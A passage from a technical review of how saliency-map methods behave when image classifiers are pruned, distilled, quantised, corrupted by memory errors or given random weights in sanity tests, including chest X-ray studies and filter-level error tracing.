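After smallest-weight pruning, most units were still active, but almost all the gradients had vanished. Grad-CAM multiplies each feature map by its average gradient, so with few gradients left, its map is blank or very faint however active the units are. Khalid and colleagues conclude that the maps fail mainly because of lost gradients rather than lost activations.

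The structure of ResNet-50 suggests why the gradients vanished. The network ends in average pooling and a linear layer, so the gradient at the last feature maps is the output layer's weight divided by 49, the number of positions. Without retraining, the output weights that remain after pruning keep their values. If Grad-CAM used the last feature maps, as it usually does, the gradients can only have vanished because pruning deleted the output weights.

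The result for random pruning fits this explanation. Deleting 95% of the output weights at random should set 95% of the gradients to zero, and 29.2% of the remaining 5% were already tiny. The total is 96.5%, which matches the table.

In that case, the blank map correctly shows that the class score no longer depends on the image. It does not show that the X-ray is free of disease, or that the earlier layers failed to detect the disease. The evidence might still be in the feature maps without affecting the score. To check, one could train a new output layer on the pruned network's activations, as Shah and colleagues did with their damaged network.

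However, active units do not prove that such evidence survives. In the intact ResNet-50, 58.4% of activations were near zero, because most units respond only to certain things in certain places. After smallest-weight pruning, the share was 3.4%, so the units were responding almost everywhere and may no longer have distinguished one image from another.

The share of near-zero gradients is also a poor warning sign by itself. It rose from 65.5% in the intact DenseNet-121 to 93.3% after pruning with GraSP, yet the pruned network's maps stayed faithful. A few feature maps with strong gradients can be enough to produce a faithful map, and rescaling the map hides a uniform drop in gradient strength.

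A Grad-CAM map can also be blank because all its values were negative and the method removed them. *Gradient-Based Interpretability Methods and Binarized Neural Networks* (2021) compared five ordinary networks with five binarized ones, whose weights take only two values. Few of the binarized networks' Grad-CAM maps looked reasonable, and one was blank. Keeping the negative values and inverting the maps made some of them look more like the ordinary networks' maps. When a map is blank, it therefore helps to inspect the gradients, the activations and the map's values before Grad-CAM removes the negative ones.

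### Sharper maps after light pruning

Light pruning may even make maps look better. Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, pruned a ResNet-18 that sorts photographs into ten classes. After each round of pruning, they reset the remaining weights to their starting values and retrained them. Accuracy stayed between 83% and 86%, even with 70% of the weights removed.

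The measure of sharpness was the Gini index, which economists use for income inequality. It is 0 if every pixel has the same attribution and approaches 1 if a single pixel has all of it. Plain gradient maps were most concentrated at about 10% pruning and Integrated Gradients maps at about 20%. At 50% pruning and above, background noise began to return.

Faithfulness followed a different pattern. For plain gradients, it was highest at 20% pruning. For Integrated Gradients, it hardly changed up to 20% and was highest at 50–70%, where the maps looked noisier. The Gini index also ignores location, so a map concentrated on a patch of sky scores as high as one equally concentrated on a parachute.

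Judging the maps by eye can be misleading too. *Smaller is Better* (Suwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) removed 10–20% of the weights from traffic-sign classifiers and describes the resulting maps as sparser and easier to understand. But the Gini index, a measure of sparsity, never changed by more than 0.01 with pruning after training, and it fell by as much as 0.25 with pruning before training. The paper argues that the index does not capture a visible improvement, since the maps follow the outlines of pedestrians more closely. That may be true, but the network does not necessarily use the outlines that appeal to a person.

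Their stronger evidence is that removing the highlighted pixels lowered accuracy faster in most of the pruned networks than in the unpruned ones. The ten-class study used the same test. A faster fall could mean that the maps are more faithful, or that pruning made the network more sensitive to any missing pixels. Removing random or unimportant pixels from both networks' inputs would help distinguish these explanations.

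Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?*, measured how much of each map lay on the object. They pruned four networks in steps, retraining after each one, until almost no weights were left. Accuracy and map scores both improved at 15% sparsity in ResNet-18 and at 25.8% in ResNet-50. No sparsity level improved both in ViT-B/32, a vision transformer.

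At high sparsity, the two ResNets' map scores held steady or rose while their accuracy fell. In one example, the unpruned ResNet-50 misclassified a tench as a sturgeon, another fish. As pruning increased, the predicted label changed to chameleon and then to Komodo dragon, while the maps increasingly emphasised the scales and the pattern of a net. Scales are part of the fish, so a map can score well on location even when the network misclassifies the fish as a reptile. In the transformers, map scores more often fell with accuracy, though some measures stayed stable.

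Other results conflict with these. Cassano and colleagues cite an earlier study in which Grad-CAM maps moved from objects to the background as pruning increased. Differences in architecture, retraining and saliency method could all contribute to the conflict, so there is no general rule that pruning by a certain amount improves a map.

### Distillation

Distillation trains a small network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a large one, the teacher. The student's weights usually start from random values rather than being copied from the teacher, so it can reach the same answer in a different way.

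Park and colleagues distilled VGG16 into a student with about a fiftieth as many weights. Among correct predictions, the brightest point of the student's map lay on the object 67% of the time, against 80% for the teacher. They suggest that the student relies on shortcuts, but they did not identify any. The student's classification performance was also much worse, with a mean average precision of 77% against 92%, so map quality and performance declined together.

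They then added a penalty for any difference between the student's and the teacher's Grad-CAM maps during training, after adjusting both for overall strength:

total error = classification error + β × ‖M_student/‖M_student‖ − M_teacher/‖M_teacher‖‖

where each M is a map, ‖·‖ is its overall size, and β determines how much the maps count. The best version raised the share of hits to 79% and the mean average precision to 81%. Maps from three other saliency methods also improved, although training had used only Grad-CAM. This suggests that the student really changed which parts of the image it used. *Good Teachers Explain* (2024) proposes a similar penalty. The drawback for diagnosis is that a map used as a training target is no longer an independent check on the student.

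A smaller study suggests that distillation itself is part of the problem. In *Evaluating the Quality of Saliency Maps for Distilled Convolutional Neural Networks*, Wilfling, Valdenegro-Toro and Zullich (2024) trained students with a tenth as many weights as their ResNet-50 teacher, five for each of several mixtures of the teacher's outputs and the correct labels. Each mixture gave an average accuracy of 80–84%, close to the teacher's 81%. Students trained on the labels alone had the maps that were most faithful and best matched the objects, so small size cannot fully explain the distilled students' poorer maps. The experiment covered only one pair of architectures and 50 classes.

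### Rounding the weights

Quantisation keeps every connection but stores each weight less precisely. Weights normally take up 32 bits each. With 8 bits a weight can have only 256 values, and with 4 bits only 16.

Rabbi, Farabe and Rahman (2026), in *Same Predictions, Different Reasons*, measured the effect on maps in five convolutional networks. They used 1,250 pictures of pizza or steak and 1,000 of motorbikes or bicycles, and rounded the weights without retraining. The table shows the average correlation between maps from the original and rounded networks:

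| Network | Grad-CAM, 8 bits | Grad-CAM, 4 bits | LIME, 8 bits | LIME, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 0.977 | 0.975 | 0.987 | 0.984 |
| VGG19 | 0.982 | 0.958 | 0.963 | 0.831 |
| ResNet18 | 0.878 | 0.715 | 0.825 | 0.556 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.811 | 0.748 | 0.384 | 0.284 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.670 | 0.593 | 0.228 | 0.109 |

How much the maps changed depended more on the architecture than on the number of bits. DenseNet161's maps hardly changed, while EfficientNet-B0's LIME maps became almost unrelated to the originals. At 8 bits, the brightest 20% of pixels in those LIME maps had an overlap of 0.14 with the brightest 20% in the originals, compared with 0.11 expected by chance. Overall accuracy fell only slightly, so it would not have revealed the change.

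The rounded networks' maps were still about as faithful as the originals. For EfficientNet-B0, the gap between the insertion and deletion scores of the Grad-CAM maps even rose from 0.243 to 0.309 at 8 bits. A map that differs from the original can therefore still describe the rounded network correctly.

Rabbi and colleagues also examined images that the original networks classified correctly and the rounded ones did not. For these images, the Grad-CAM maps from the original and rounded networks had negative average correlations, as low as −0.63 for the food pictures at 8 bits. The researchers conclude that the wrong answers came with a shift to different parts of the image.

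That conclusion holds only if both maps are for the same class. In a two-class network, evidence for pizza usually counts against steak. Suppose four regions contribute 3, 1, −1 and −3 to "pizza", and −3, −1, 1 and 3 to "steak". After removing negative values, Grad-CAM gives [3, 1, 0, 0] for pizza and [0, 0, 1, 3] for steak, which have a correlation of −0.67. If the software drew each map for the predicted label, a change in that label could produce the negative correlation even if the evidence had barely changed.

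### Memory errors

A fault in a computer's memory can also change a weight, and the effect depends on which bit it flips. In the usual 32-bit format, one bit stores the sign, 23 store the digits, and eight store an exponent that sets the scale. Flipping the lowest digit bit changes a weight of 0.5 by about 0.00000006, while flipping the highest exponent bit turns it into about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

Ruospo, Pappalardo and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability of Deep Neural Networks*, held individual bits at 0 or 1 in a digit classifier and an object detector, testing roughly 9,000 faults in most layers. All the harmful faults were in exponent bits. They used only 37 digit images and seven photographs, so they may have missed rarer effects. For number formats without an exponent, *RAPID-DNN* (2026) identifies the sign bit and the most significant bits as the most dangerous.

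*Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) distinguishes errors in stored weights from errors in activations. A weight error affects every image until the computer reloads the weight, while an activation error affects only the image being processed, so running that image again should reveal the error. A hardware fault can also leave a weight permanently stuck at zero, which has the same effect as pruning the weight without retraining. *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (2026) describes this fault as common.

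These studies measure the effects of memory errors by the network's predictions, so there is little evidence of how such errors affect maps. *Efficient Triple Modular Redundancy for Reliability Enhancement of DNNs Using Explainable AI* (2025) does use attributions, but to predict which weights need protection. It identifies the important weights with layer-wise relevance propagation and reports that errors in them reduce accuracy more than errors elsewhere.

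The formula for class activation maps suggests that if an error makes one output weight enormous, a single feature map will dominate the class activation map for that label. After rescaling, the map will show where that filter responds, regardless of what else the network has detected. An experiment could test this by flipping one exponent bit at a time and comparing the maps for many images with those of the intact network.

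## Replacing learned weights with random ones

Pruning and memory errors leave at least some of a network's learned weights in place, but a network with random weights in every layer can only guess. If its saliency maps still look like those of the trained network, the method that produced them cannot help anyone find a fault in the weights. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, by Adebayo and colleagues, uses this idea to test saliency methods, so its results indicate which maps are worth consulting when a network may be faulty.

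### How the test works

The test needs a trained network, a saliency method and some images. It has four steps:

1. Compute the map for each image with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the output layer with random numbers.
3. Compute each map again for the same class, and measure how similar it is to the original.
4. Randomise the next layer down as well and repeat step 3, until no learned weights remain.

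Adebayo and colleagues call this cascading randomisation. They also randomised one layer at a time, keeping the others intact, to find out how much a map depends on each layer. Wang and colleagues mention another option, shuffling a layer's trained weights. Shuffling keeps the same set of values, so a change in the map cannot come merely from larger or smaller weights.

An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network, so it would always fail the test. Yet Adebayo and colleagues found that its output closely resembles the maps of some saliency methods. A viewer may therefore mistake the outline of a bird for the network's reason for answering "bird", when the outline comes from the photograph alone.

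A companion test randomises the training labels instead of the weights. Adebayo and colleagues trained copies of their smaller networks on the same pictures with shuffled labels until the copies matched those labels on more than 95% of the pictures. They could do this only by memorising the labels, and they did no better than chance on new pictures. The test compares their maps with those of networks trained on the true labels. If a network trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses produced the same maps as one trained on the real diagnoses, the maps could not be showing how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

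### Which maps changed

Most of the results come from Inception v3, a photograph classifier that the researchers randomised in 17 blocks, and from small networks that classify handwritten digits or items of clothing:

| Method | With random weights | After training on shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Changed | Changed |
| Grad-CAM | Changed | Changed, with more disconnected areas |
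| Integrated Gradients, gradient × input | Outline stayed, signs changed | Outline stayed, signs changed |
| Guided backpropagation | No change | Some change, but most of the digit stayed highlighted |

Guided Grad-CAM did not change with random weights either. Adebayo and colleagues also tried guided backpropagation on a network that estimates children's ages from bone X-rays. The maps from the trained network and from a completely random one were virtually indistinguishable.

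Part of the result for the guided methods came from a bug in the original code, which Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) confirmed in *When Explanations Lie*. The bug kept these maps identical even when the early layers were random. In the paper's own experiments, randomising the last layer still left the guided backpropagation map unchanged. The method therefore depends on some of the weights, but hardly on those that turn the network's features into a decision.

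Integrated Gradients and gradient × input keep the outline because they multiply gradients by pixel values. Suppose four pixels have the values 0, 0, 1 and 1. If the trained network's gradients are 0.4, −0.9, 0.7 and −0.2, the product is 0, 0, 0.7 and −0.2. If a random network's gradients are −0.6, 0.3, −0.5 and 0.8, the product is 0, 0, −0.5 and 0.8. Both maps mark only the last two pixels, though with opposite signs. Adebayo and colleagues multiplied images by random numbers and found that the images' structure dominated the results, especially for digits on a black background.

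The plain gradient can mark edges without training. Adebayo and colleagues show this for a network with one 3 by 3 filter followed by ReLU and a sum over all positions. The gradient at a pixel is the sum of the filter weights for the neighbouring positions where the unit is active. In a uniform area, all nine positions are in the same state, so every pixel gets the same gradient. At an edge, only some positions are active, so the gradient differs from that in the surrounding area, whatever the filter's weights are. This may be why SmoothGrad's maps do not turn into pure noise when the network's weights are randomised. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) counts SmoothGrad as passing, but describes its map for a randomised network as a noisy edge detector.

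Whether Grad-CAM passes also depends on the measure. Adebayo and colleagues list it among the methods that pass, but by SSIM its maps for Inception v3 stayed about as close to the originals as those of the guided methods. Grad-CAM maps are coarse and smooth, and two smooth maps can share large uniform areas even if their peaks differ. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) notes the opposite conflict in the same study, where maps that looked very similar differed clearly by some measures.

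### How guided backpropagation redraws the image

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, explain why guided backpropagation can produce a clear picture from random weights. They start with a network that has one layer of random filters, a ReLU, and a layer that computes the class scores. For a small patch y of the image, the guided map is proportional to

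Σᵢ max(vᵢ, 0) × wᵢ × [wᵢ·y > 0]

where wᵢ is a filter, vᵢ is the weight that connects its response at this patch to the class score, and the bracket is 1 if the filter responds to the patch and 0 if it does not.

In one example, the patch has two pixels, y = (1, 0), and the filters are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Each filter occurs twice, once with an output weight of 1 and once with −1.

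The last two filters respond negatively to the patch, so ReLU switches them off. The remaining filters all point at least partly in the direction of the patch. The plain gradient adds them with both signs, which gives (1, 1) + (1, −1) − (1, 1) − (1, −1) = (0, 0). Guided backpropagation drops the negative output weights and gets (1, 1) + (1, −1) = (2, 0). This is a brighter copy of the patch, because the parts of the filters that do not match the patch cancel out.

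With truly random weights, the plain gradient does not cancel completely, which leaves noise. The guided sum gets closer to the patch as the number of filters grows, and combining all the patches reconstructs the image. The choice of class makes almost no difference, because about half of the output weights are positive for any class, with roughly the same average.

The argument holds only when there are many filters relative to the size of a patch. Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand filters are enough to copy the image accurately if each covers 3 by 3 pixels in colour. When they replaced the filters with units that each take the whole image as input, even 70,000 units gave a worse picture than 64 filters. Deconvolution, the older method that also discards negative gradients, produced only noise in the simplest network. It began to reproduce the image once Nie and colleagues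 added max-pooling, which keeps only the largest activation in each small area.

A trained network's filters are spread unevenly over possible patterns, so some patches activate none of them and disappear from the map. Nie and colleagues call the result partial image recovery. It looks convincing because the plain background vanishes while the object's outlines remain.

To see which layers are responsible, the researchers loaded trained weights into the first layers of the VGG-16 network and left the later ones random. The more convolutional layers had trained weights, the more of the background disappeared. Once all the convolutional layers had them, using trained rather than random weights in the final, fully connected layers made almost no difference. The researchers also altered a photograph of a panda slightly so that the network labelled it "busby", a kind of fur hat. The plain gradient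 map changed a great deal, while the guided map stayed almost the same.

A guided map might reveal damaged filters in the early layers, but it is a poor way to find faults in the layers that determine the label.

### How relevance settles into one pattern

Sixt and colleagues found a related problem in methods that pass relevance back through the network, including several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Their proof concerns the z⁺-rule, which counts only positive contributions. For a whole network, the rule amounts to

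R₀ = Z₁Z₂…ZₙRₙ

where Rₙ is the relevance at the output, R₀ is the map, and each matrix Z holds the shares that one layer passes down. None of these shares can be negative.

Suppose every layer has two units. The left unit passes 70% of its relevance to the left unit below and 30% to the right one, and the right unit passes 40% to the left and 60% to the right. One map starts with all the relevance on the left and another with all of it on the right:

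| Layers passed | Start on the left | Start on the right | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| 1 | (0.700, 0.300) | (0.400, 0.600) | 0.3 |
| 2 | (0.610, 0.390) | (0.520, 0.480) | 0.09 |
| 3 | (0.583, 0.417) | (0.556, 0.444) | 0.027 |

Each layer mixes the values, and without negative shares the mixing only brings the two maps closer together. After enough layers, the product of the matrices is nearly cγᵀ, where c is a fixed pattern over the pixels and γ is a list of weights. For any relevance v that arrives from the later layers, the map is then

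(cγᵀ)v = (γ·v)c

The later layers determine only the number γ·v, which makes the whole pattern brighter or darker. Rescaling removes even that.

Sixt and colleagues measured how quickly different starting values converge to the same pattern during the backward pass in real networks. They started with two lists of random numbers and tracked their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the patterns match. With most of the modified rules, the similarity reached at least 0.99 on VGG-16 and ResNet-50. In a network with only six layers, the median similarity for the z⁺-rule was above 0.999999.

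The converging methods also produced almost the same map whichever class they explained. The SSIM between maps for the correct class and for a random class was close to 1, compared with 0.4 to 0.8 for the other methods. For one photograph, the z⁺-rule produced practically identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel", so these maps could not show whether damage to the last layer had made the network confuse the two.

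DeepLIFT did not converge, because its positive and negative contributions influence each other during the backward pass. When Sixt and colleagues separated them, DeepLIFT converged too, which is good evidence for their explanation. The basic LRP rule also does not converge, since it keeps negative contributions and gives the same result as gradient × input in these networks.

A popular compromise uses the basic rule for the last layers and a converging rule for the convolutional ones. On VGG-16, randomizing the weights made whole areas of the resulting maps brighter or darker but didn't change the fine detail within each area.

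Sixt and colleagues suggest that few people noticed the problem because the usual test photographs contain only one kind of object, so a map that ignores the class still highlights the right object. They also say the problem may not matter for every use. For example, local features in a brain scan may be enough to indicate Alzheimer's disease if the scan contains no evidence for a competing answer.

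### When both maps should look alike

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that similar maps from a trained and a random network do not prove that a method ignores the network. In a picture of a handwritten digit, the digit is the only thing to respond to, so a random network's map may highlight it, and the trained network's map should too. The maps then agree because of the picture, so comparing them doesn't show whether the method ignores the network.

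In statistical terms, the task is a confounder, because it determines both what the network learns and which images the researchers use for the test. Yona and Greenfeld therefore propose to consider several tasks that the same image could belong to:

effect(x) = Σₜ P(t | x) × [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)]

where S is the saliency map, Mₜ is a network trained for task t, M′ is a random network, and P(t | x) is the probability that image x comes from task t. The original test uses only one ordinary task.

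They then designed tasks in which a trained network has to use an unusual part of the image. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to classify each digit as complete or incomplete. In another, they added a rectangle or a circle to some pictures of digits and trained one network to recognise the shape and another the digit. They also placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, where only the espresso determined the label. In every task, guided backpropagation gave clearly different maps for trained and random networks, and in the two-object tasks it highlighted the relevant object.

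These examples show that guided backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned, but they are consistent with the narrower finding that it barely responds to the last layers. The trained and random networks in these comparisons also differed in their early layers, and training on the espresso task could have taught the early filters to ignore baboons. Randomising only the last layer of the espresso network would show whether that layer affects the map. If the guided map still highlighted the espresso, it would be showing what the earlier layers pick out, whether or not the network still used the espresso to answer.

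Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may be too weak for choosing between methods, because both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation pass their version of it.

### What randomisation leaves intact

Binder and colleagues found that the randomization test often disagrees with tests of faithfulness. They covered the most highlighted regions of 1,000 photographs with blurred patches and measured how quickly the probability of the correct class fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly outperformed the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, although they had done worse on the randomization test. *Hidden Monotonicity* (Zimmermann and Loho, 2026) found a similar result for locating objects. With the best choice of layer, guided backpropagation hit the object in 89% of photographs, compared with 80% for Integrated Gradients and 46% for random maps.

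One reason for the conflict is that SSIM rewards noisy maps, as Binder and colleagues proved. Another is that randomising from the top down leaves much of the network's behaviour in place. They divide the network into two parts:

f(x) = g(φ(x), θ)

where φ is the lower part, which keeps its learned weights, and g is the upper part, whose weights θ become random. If φ does not respond to a pixel, nothing in g can bring that pixel back. A faithful map should give it a value near zero before and after randomising. When Binder and colleagues randomised VGG-16 above its twelfth layer, features such as faces and the outline of a fish kept standing out, while the surface of a lake and patches of grass remained unimportant.

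Strong activations in the lower part also tend to stay influential. Suppose one group of activations is at least K times as large as another, and random weights connect both groups to a unit above. If the large group's total contribution is positive, the probability that the small group contributes even more is at most

½ − arctan(K√(n_L/n_S))/π

where n_L and n_S are the numbers of large and small activations. For K = 10 and groups of equal size, this is about 3%. If there are 100 times as many small activations, it rises to 25%, so a large area of weak activations can still outweigh a small, bright one fairly often.

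Skip connections preserve even more, because each block in a ResNet adds its result to a copy of its input, and that copy reaches the next block even if the block's own weights are random. Binder and colleagues randomised one layer near the top of ResNet-34 and found that the scores for the 1,000 classes still correlated strongly with the original scores, and that the map barely changed. They separated the map into the part that came through the skip connection, which was almost unchanged, and the weaker part that came through the random weights, which had changed completely.

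If the network behaves in much the same way after some of its weights are randomized, a similar map is correct. Testers should therefore record how much the class scores change at every step. An unchanged map is more suspicious when the scores have changed completely than when they have stayed the same.

Binder and colleagues accept that if changing the weights changes the network's predictions, it should also change the map. But they recommend using the test only to decide whether randomising the weights affects the map, not to rank the methods that pass. They also doubt that a mostly random network resembles anything people use. Randomising from the bottom up might be more informative, since it would remove the strong activations that otherwise persist.

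### Two repaired versions

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes two new versions of the randomisation test. The smooth version uses sampling to reduce the effect of noise, so a method no longer gets a good result just because its maps are speckled. The efficient version needs no similarity measure. It randomises the whole network and checks whether the maps become more complex, on the reasoning that a network without learned weights should produce less orderly maps.

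Entropy is one way to measure complexity. It sorts the pixels into bins by their attribution and computes

H = −Σₖ pₖ log₂ pₖ

where pₖ is the share of pixels in bin k. A map whose pixels all have the same value has an entropy of 0, and a map whose pixels are spread evenly over four bins has an entropy of 2.

The efficient version avoids the bias of SSIM but does not measure location. If a map has one bright spot on the dog before randomising and an equally bright spot on the sky afterwards, its complexity has not changed, so the saliency method would wrongly appear not to depend on the weights. The opposite mistake is possible with guided backpropagation. Nie and colleagues found that its maps contain more detail from the image when VGG-16 is random than when it is trained, so their complexity may rise even though the method barely uses the later layers. Because the efficient version compares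 only the trained network with a completely random one, it cannot show which layers a map depends on.

### Chest X-rays

Unlike the studies above, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, set a natural threshold for how much a map must change to pass. They trained Inception v3 to detect pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) in one set of chest X-rays and pneumonia in another. For each method, they calculated the average SSIM of 50 random pairs of maps from the trained network. A method passed if the similarity between the trained and the fully random network's maps was below this average, meaning that randomizing the network changed the map more than switching to a different patient typically did.

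Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM passed on both the pneumothorax and the pneumonia images. The other five methods, including the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, failed on the pneumothorax images, and two of those five also failed on the pneumonia images.

This is nearly the reverse of what Adebayo and colleagues found, but the two studies tested different things. Arun and colleagues judged the methods after randomising every layer, including the early ones, on which guided backpropagation does depend. They also gave each method its own threshold, the SSIM between its maps for different patients. A speckled method with an SSIM of 0.05 between patients and 0.08 between the trained and random networks would fail, although its maps from the two networks have almost nothing in common. A smooth method with 0.6 between patients and 0.5 between networks would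 pass, although its maps changed far less.

XRAI, which adds up attributions over whole regions of an image, failed on both sets. The image itself determines the regions, whichever network is in use, and this may keep the maps similar. Yet XRAI was the best of the eight at locating disease. The score was the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 if every diseased pixel ranks above every healthy one:

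| Source of the map | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Average of the areas marked in other X-rays | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

An average of the marked areas, which is the same for every patient and uses no network, located pneumonia better than every saliency method except XRAI. With SmoothGrad and a smoothed form of Integrated Gradients, maps from the network with random weights located pneumonia better than maps from the trained network. A map can therefore fall on the diseased part of the lung just because that disease tends to occur there.

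Arun and colleagues also compared two networks they had trained separately on the same images. On the pneumothorax set, the SSIM between the two networks' maps was 0.643 for XRAI and 0.176 for SmoothGrad. Two working networks can thus have very different maps, so low similarity to the original network's maps does not by itself mean that a network has lost what it learned. Detecting damage with SmoothGrad would require comparing the suspect network with an earlier copy of itself.

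### What a pass proves

Developers of new saliency methods now often include the test in their papers. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) reports that the rank correlation between its original maps and those made after randomisation falls as more layers of a ResNet-18 become random. *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021) randomised all the weights of a small network and found that every method it compared passed. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies the weight and label tests to networks that locate and name objects.

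Passing this test shows that a map depends on the network's weights, but not that it highlights what the network uses in the image. A program could use the weights to seed a random number generator and display the numbers as a heatmap. Any change in the weights would produce an unrelated heatmap, so the program would pass, although its output would have nothing to do with the image. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) found little similarity between its maps before and after randomising, but this does not establish its conclusion that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees".

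The test also does far more damage than most real faults. A method that reacts when a whole layer becomes random might not react to one faulty weight or to light pruning. Researchers could measure a method's sensitivity by randomising 1%, 5% and 20% of a layer's weights and comparing each change in the maps with the change in the network's accuracy. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* later used re-initialised weights as one of several planted bugs.

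A map that passes may also fail to identify wrong answers, as the Grad-CAM maps of Chapagai and colleagues did at the training hospital.

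## Finding the faulty parts inside the network

A map over the image can show that a wrong answer depended on the background, but repairing the network also requires knowing which filters or weights to change. In *Where do Models go Wrong?*, Levin, Shu and colleagues (2022) therefore computed saliency for the weights instead of the pixels.

### From pixels to filters

The plain gradient map measures how strongly each pixel influences the class score. Levin and colleagues measured how strongly each weight influences the loss L, which is the error that training reduces. For an image with a known correct label, the saliency of weight θᵢ is

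sᵢ = |∂L/∂θᵢ|

The image must not come from the training set, because training has already brought the gradients for those images close to zero.

A network has too many weights to inspect one by one, and the weights of a filter work together to detect an edge, a texture or a shape. The second step therefore averages the saliency over the nₖ weights of each filter k:

sₖ = (1/nₖ) Σᵢ sᵢ

Filters in early layers have larger averages for almost every image. Levin and colleagues suggest that this is because edges and textures occur everywhere, early layers have fewer filters, and a change in an early filter affects all later layers. The third step corrects for this by comparing each filter with its own usual level:

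ŝₖ = (sₖ − μₖ)/σₖ

where μₖ and σₖ are the mean and standard deviation of the filter's saliency over all the validation images. Suppose an early filter usually has a saliency of 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.10, and reaches 0.60 for a particular image. A late filter usually has 0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.01, and reaches 0.06. The late filter's raw value is only a tenth of the early filter's, but its standardised value is 4, compared with 1.

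In ResNet-50, misclassified images had higher standardised values on average than correctly classified ones, especially in the late layers. Levin and colleagues take this as a sign that the salient filters are malfunctioning. But much of the difference follows from the loss itself. If only two labels are plausible and the loss is the usual −log p, where p is the probability of the correct label, then

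∂L/∂θᵢ = (1 − p) × ∂(z_wrong − z_correct)/∂θᵢ

where each z is a class score. The factor 1 − p is 0.05 for a correct answer with p = 0.95, and 0.95 for a wrong answer with p = 0.05. Every filter's raw saliency is then 19 times as high for the wrong answer, even if the class scores depend on the weights in exactly the same way. The calculation also requires the correct label, so it can help explain a known mistake but cannot find unknown ones.

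### Switching off the highlighted filters

Levin and colleagues tested whether the highlighted filters cause the errors by switching them off for every misclassified photograph in the validation set of ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. Switching off the 100 most salient filters lowered the probability of the wrong label by up to 30%, compared with about 7% for 100 random filters. Switching off the least salient filters did not affect this probability.

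The best result, correcting 12% of the errors, came at about 30 filters, roughly 0.1% of the network. With more filters, the share of corrected errors fell, probably because the right answer depends on some of the same filters. The probability of the correct label rose by less than two percentage points at best, so most of the probability that the wrong label lost must have gone to other wrong labels.

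The most salient filters for wrong answers tend to be in late layers, while the random filters they are compared with come from the whole network. Random filters from the same layers as the salient ones would be a fairer control.

A large gradient shows that changing a filter would reduce the loss, but the filter may not be faulty. For example, a filter might detect fins correctly while a later layer treats fins as evidence for the wrong animal. Switching off the filter could then correct the answer, even though the fault is in the later layer's weights.

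### Errors with a common cause

If two images trigger the same fault, they should have similar saliency profiles. Levin and colleagues found that the images with profiles most similar to a misclassified image's mostly had the same true and predicted labels, sometimes swapped. When the network mistook a great Pyrenees for a kuvasz (both are large white dogs), the most similar profiles came from other images in which it confused these breeds. In one group of images in which the network confused beagles and basset hounds, the photographs either showed the dog from above or left out its legs, whose length is a major difference between the breeds.

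The choice of layers also affects which similarities the comparison finds. In VGG-19, images with similar profiles in the early layers shared basic properties such as colour, while those with similar profiles in the late layers shared more abstract ones.

The researchers then adjusted a few filters with a single training step on one misclassified image, and repeated this separately for more than 10,000 images. Adjusting the 150 most salient filters corrected the image as often as adjusting the whole network. This is not very surprising, because a training step changes the weights with the largest gradients most. For each image, they also checked the ten misclassified images from a separate test set whose profiles were most similar to its own. Adjusting the salient filters corrected more of these than adjusting the same number of random or least salient filters. This result is better evidence,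 and it suggests that the errors had a common cause.

However, errors with similar profiles may need different repairs. Mistaking a great Pyrenees for a kuvasz requires the opposite correction to the reverse mistake, but the two errors can have the same profile because the method ignores the sign of the gradient. Both experiments also counted only misclassified images, so anyone using the method for repairs would need to check how many previously correct classifications become wrong.

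### From the filters back to the image

Levin and colleagues also looked for the parts of an image that trigger the salient filters. They multiplied the values of the chosen filters in the profile by 100, then computed which pixels would most strongly move the real profile towards this exaggerated one. For a photograph of a great white shark that ResNet-50 labelled "killer whale", the resulting map highlighted a seal and a boat. Covering these areas changed the probabilities as follows:

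| Covered area | "Great white shark" | "Killer whale" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.1% | 78.4% |
| Seal | 11.8% | 53.5% |
| Seal and boat | 43.9% | 24.2% |
| Seal, boat and fainter highlighted areas | 58.7% | 12.9% |

So the seal alone did not explain the error. When the researchers pasted the highlighted region into 40 other shark photographs, the probability of "killer whale" rose in 39 of them, by 3.75% on average. They suggest that the network associates sea creatures next to man-made structures with killer whales, because many of ImageNet's killer whale pictures include such structures.

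They also covered highlighted areas outside the main object in a large set of misclassified images. On average, this made the correct label more probable and the wrong one less probable, while covering random pixels had no significant effect. This shows that the maps contain useful information, but a direct comparison would still be needed to show whether tracing the error through the filters works better than an ordinary saliency map for the wrong label.

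### What single units do

Researchers had already been removing units one at a time to find out what each contributes. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether units that respond mainly to one class matter most. They measured a unit's selectivity as

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest)/(μ_max + μ_rest)

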